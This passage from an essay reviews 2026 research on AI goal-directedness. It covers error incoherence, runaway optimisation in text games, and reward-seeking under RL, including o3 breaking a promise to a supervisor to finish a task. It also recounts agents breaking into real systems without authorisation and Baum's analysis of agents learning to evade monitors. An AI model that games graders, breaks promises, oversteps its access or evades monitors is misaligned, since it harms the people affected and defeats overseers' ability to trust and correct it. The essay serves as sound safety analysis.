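A model that always answers 14 behaves as if it were aiming at 14. If it alternated between 6 and 14 instead, its errors would be just as large on average, but it would no longer behave as if it were aiming at a particular answer.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks including science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected,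 Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, whereas one would expect more consistent responses from a system with a settled plan to avoid being shut down.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, they were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy the steps of an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

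Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are the best experimental evidence for the reassuring side, but they are easy to overinterpret. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes steadier. If a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger one has 5 and 15, incoherence rises from 50% to 75% although variance falls by more than two thirds.

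Scattered results also don't prove that a system lacks a goal. A climber who tries five routes up a mountain and gets stuck in a different place each time is still single-minded about reaching the summit. A model that fails a software repair differently each time may also be trying as hard as it can to finish the repair. Averaging can easily remove some of the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

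The study's most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that its tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, the models' training objectives matched those answers fairly well. If developers specify an objective badly, the researchers expect the resulting bias to become the main source of error as models grow more capable, because the other sources shrink. The study therefore counts against the fear that a model will develop a strange goal of its own and pursue it consistently, but it has much less bearing on Russell's fear that people will give a capable machine the wrong goal.

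### When balance breaks down

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) looked for a different failure, in which a model that should balance several goals ends up pursuing one. They tested two small and now outdated models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple games played in text:

- harvest a resource that grows back faster when more of it is left
- keep one quantity near a target, despite random changes
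- keep two such quantities near their targets at once
- add to two stockpiles, with at most 10 units to divide between them each turn and a smaller reward for each extra unit

Each game lasted 100 turns, and each model played 10 games. On every turn the model saw the whole history of the game and a separate score for each goal, so the objective included everything that mattered.

Both models mostly managed the single target. In the harvesting game, Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little, often in a repeating cycle such as 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4. The striking failures occurred in the games with two goals, often after many turns of sensible play. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of one resource in steps of five units, from 15 to 20 to 25 and so on, with few interruptions. By turn 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above a target of 100.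 The model earned one point for each unit consumed and lost ten for each unit of excess, so it was gaining 325 points and losing nearly 110,000.

In a run of the stockpile game, Haiku divided its units fairly evenly for the first few turns, but from the eleventh turn on it put all ten units each turn into one stockpile. It finished with 1,076 units in one stockpile and 154 in the other, where an even split would have put 615 in each. Its last ten units earned less than one point, while the penalty for imbalance was 460 points.

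Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models were not simply confused, because the failures "systematically resemble runaway optimisers". The failures do resemble them in that one quantity grew without limit while the model neglected the rest. But an optimising system chooses actions by how well they score, and these actions scored so badly that a system optimising only for points would have stopped at once.

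Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations without choosing between them. The models may have copied their own recent answers, since a list that runs 15, 20, 25 is easy to continue. They may assume by default that more is better, or they may have learned in training to add up their goals at a fixed exchange rate, which favours putting all their effort into one goal. Long repetitive sessions may also change a model's internal state. Running the games without the history, which the tasks don't require, would help separate these explanations. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, copying would be the likely cause.

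The explanation matters for the risk because a machine stuck in a pattern could waste a factory's steel but would have no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also do not report how often the failures happened. Some runs went well throughout, and in the stockpile game a reminder to balance the two goals improved performance but did not fix the problem. The experiment is good evidence that a model can understand a balanced objective and still drift away from it during a long task, but weak evidence that the model was maximising anything.

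### Siding with the grader

A model in reinforcement learning can earn high scores either by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. The two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader. To change those beliefs, they trained the model under study on thousands of fictional memos, news articles and manuals written by a language model. In one version of the fiction, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other version reverses these preferences. The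 choice doesn't affect how the code runs, so a model that switches whenever the grader's supposed preference changes is following the grader.

The researchers did not just state the preferences in the instructions, because a capable model might suspect a test and behave accordingly. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

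Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read. The trend was clear on short programming problems and weaker or mixed on some of the other sets.

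Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

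Before it read any of the invented documents, the late model had broken the promise about as often as in the 87% case. When it came to believe that the grader wanted honesty, it nearly always kept the promise, so it doesn't seem to have been devoted to either finishing tasks or honesty. In both cases the documents set the leadership's wishes against the grader's, and the leadership's had much less influence. A similar difference appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports.

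This is the clearest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make one consideration outweigh others, as Salib and Goldstein feared. But nobody released the model in that form, and safety training might have changed the result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a researcher who posts as vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be right, and reinforcement learning may make only some models reward-seekers.

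What training rewards seems to matter. When Højmark and colleagues studied models trained to cheat on programming tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives a reason to expect such cheating even when nobody teaches it on purpose, because language models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them for reward.

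A model's written reasoning sometimes shows what it is trying to do. Højmark and colleagues quote late versions of o3 reasoning openly about how to satisfy a grader, in examples they chose for their vividness. But a model can also act on a belief without writing it down. They cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity picked up signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned one. Written reasoning can also be so plentiful that it is hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose extensive speculation about what its testers wanted "permits nearly any interpretation".

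### How much like a pure optimiser a reward-seeker is

A model that wants a high score for its current task has a goal that ends with the task, like the coffee robot's. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker this way, and argues that training could just as plausibly produce several similar motives with different risks. For instance, a model might want its grader's approval so that it can avoid retraining and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure cannot tell these models apart. Yet some would be much more dangerous than others, because only a model protecting a long-term goal has a use for power after the current task ends.

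Reward-seeking may also depend on the situation a model is in. Højmark and colleagues take this view, and suggest that a model might follow ordinary habits in conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in general by the patterns of computation that influence their actions, many of which are triggered by particular contexts. One example, taken from earlier work, is a routine that grabs rubbish whenever it appears near the centre of view.

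A collection of such patterns is not a pure optimiser, because no single objective determines which pattern controls its behaviour, but it could act like one throughout a task. A model that behaves considerately in conversation but ruthlessly in coding jobs would pass a conversational safety test and still do harm when coding.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers train models on a growing variety of tasks, partly in the hope that what the models learn will apply everywhere. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a mathematical model of training, proposes that this variety makes reward-seeking more likely.

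Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can run 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. A model needs 20 attempts at one kind of task to learn the knack of it, or 400 attempts of any kind to learn the general habit of working out what the grader checks. With 10 kinds of task, the model gets 100 attempts at each. It has learned every knack after 200 attempts in total, so it has little use for the general habit. With 100 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each, which is too few to learn any knack, so only the general habit improves its score.

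*Physics of RL* presents a fuller model of this kind. Each attempt at a task either involves thinking about reward or doesn't, both approaches improve with practice, and practice at one task partly carries over to similar ones. In simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough, and the rarer it was, the more variety this took.

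The result depends on two assumptions: that thinking about reward helps on average, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skill does. The post describes some of its simplifications as unrealistic and advises against taking the details too seriously. A reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over well between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. So varied training should favour every broadly useful skill, including the ones developers want.

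Measurements could eventually settle some of these questions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

How common a behaviour is at the start matters too, according to a study of actual training. The developers who wrote the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrowed an idea from population genetics to predict how their model's habits would change during reinforcement learning. In their formula, the push that a behaviour receives from each batch of training is proportional to

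π × Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour and Ā is how much better than average those answers score. A habit found in 20% of answers with an advantage of 0.1 gets a push of 0.02, while one found in 1% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 gets only 0.005. A habit that never appears gets no push at all, however well it would have paid. The developers compared such predictions with the results of 318 training runs, and used them to design filters and changes to the reward that suppressed unwanted habits, such as needless formatting.

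If the same formula governs reward-seeking, what a model learns from human text still matters after reinforcement learning begins, because it determines how often the model seeks reward at the start. This gives developers an opportunity to intervene, although human text contains many examples of reward-seeking, such as students who study to pass the exam rather than to learn the subject.

A model that never thinks about reward can still be dangerously single-minded. In the discussion of the *Physics of RL* post, a reader imagined an AI whose training rewarded it for improving its user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. One version of the AI seizes control of its own reward signal, while another never thinks about reward but forces the user to exercise forever under threat of death. A test for reward-seeking would detect only the first, though the second would be about as bad for the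 user.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had authorised the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Their main aim appeared to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

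Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between July and September. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

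Mistaken beliefs about their situation may partly explain the models' behaviour in Anthropic's cases, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may break into a real system without meaning any harm. But the models had evidence that the systems were real, and gave it too little weight. It would be useful to know whether such errors usually favour carrying on with the task. Four break-ins can't settle this, because a model that mistook a simulation for the real world and stopped would not have caused an incident to report.

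The reports fit less well with the idea that the agents wanted power for its own sake. The agents did gain some power by getting access to another company's systems, but they seem to have wanted it for a task or a score, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. An agent that valued power for itself would have had reason to keep its access after the test and to hide it.

Narrow pursuit of a task explains most of the behaviour METR and Anthropic describe. The goals were small and would have ended with the test, yet the agents overrode other people's rights to reach them. LeCun argued in 2019 that a robot's interest in survival lasts only as long as its errand, but these agents did their damage while still carrying out their tasks. The incidents support the claim that an agent with a harmless-looking goal can cause harm without hatred or ambition, though they do not directly support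 the much stronger claim that such agents would go on to take control from people permanently.

### Rules as obstacles

The human text used to train a model must include many explanations of why people should not break into computers. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) tries to explain how a model could understand safety rules and break them anyway. Baum analyses incentives but does not examine the agents involved.

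Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose that success is worth 10 points and getting caught costs 20. If the agent obeys the rule, it succeeds 30% of the time and averages 3 points. If it breaks the rule, it succeeds 90% of the time and averages

9 − 20d

where d is the chance that the monitor catches it. Breaking the rule pays whenever d is below 30%. At 50% the agent would average −1 and do better to obey. If practice teaches it to avoid the monitor, so that d falls to 10%, it averages 7 by breaking the rule, and the penalty would have to exceed 60 points to deter it. More training has then made the agent less safe, although its developers punished every violation they saw.

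An agent trained in this way can come to treat a safety rule as an obstacle to get round. Baum contrasts this with treating the rule as evidence of what the people who wrote it wanted. For example, someone who sees a "do not use the north door" sign as an obstacle will climb through the north window, while someone who asks what the sign is for will stay out of the north side of the building.

Baum argues that the same incentives can favour motivated reasoning, even when the grader never looks at the reasoning. An agent that concludes "this is probably only a simulation" can carry on and collect its reward, so training can make such reasoning more common. This might help explain why Anthropic's models gave too little weight to signs that their surroundings were real, though nobody has shown that it does.

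The tests that developers use for training can also make AI systems more single-minded. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a sandbox, a closed environment in which an automatic scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. The scorer rewards completing the task even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop, so the best policy in the sandbox is to act like a pure optimiser.

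Developers also train models to respect safety rules, but Baum doubts that this is enough. An agent that can tell safety training from task training may learn to respect the rules only where it expects somebody to check. It could then explain in conversation why an attack would be wrong, and still launch one during a task. Better monitors would help for a while, but each improvement also rewards the agents that learn to evade it. Baum calls this a game of cat and mouse in which losing even once may be catastrophic if the agents become capable enough.
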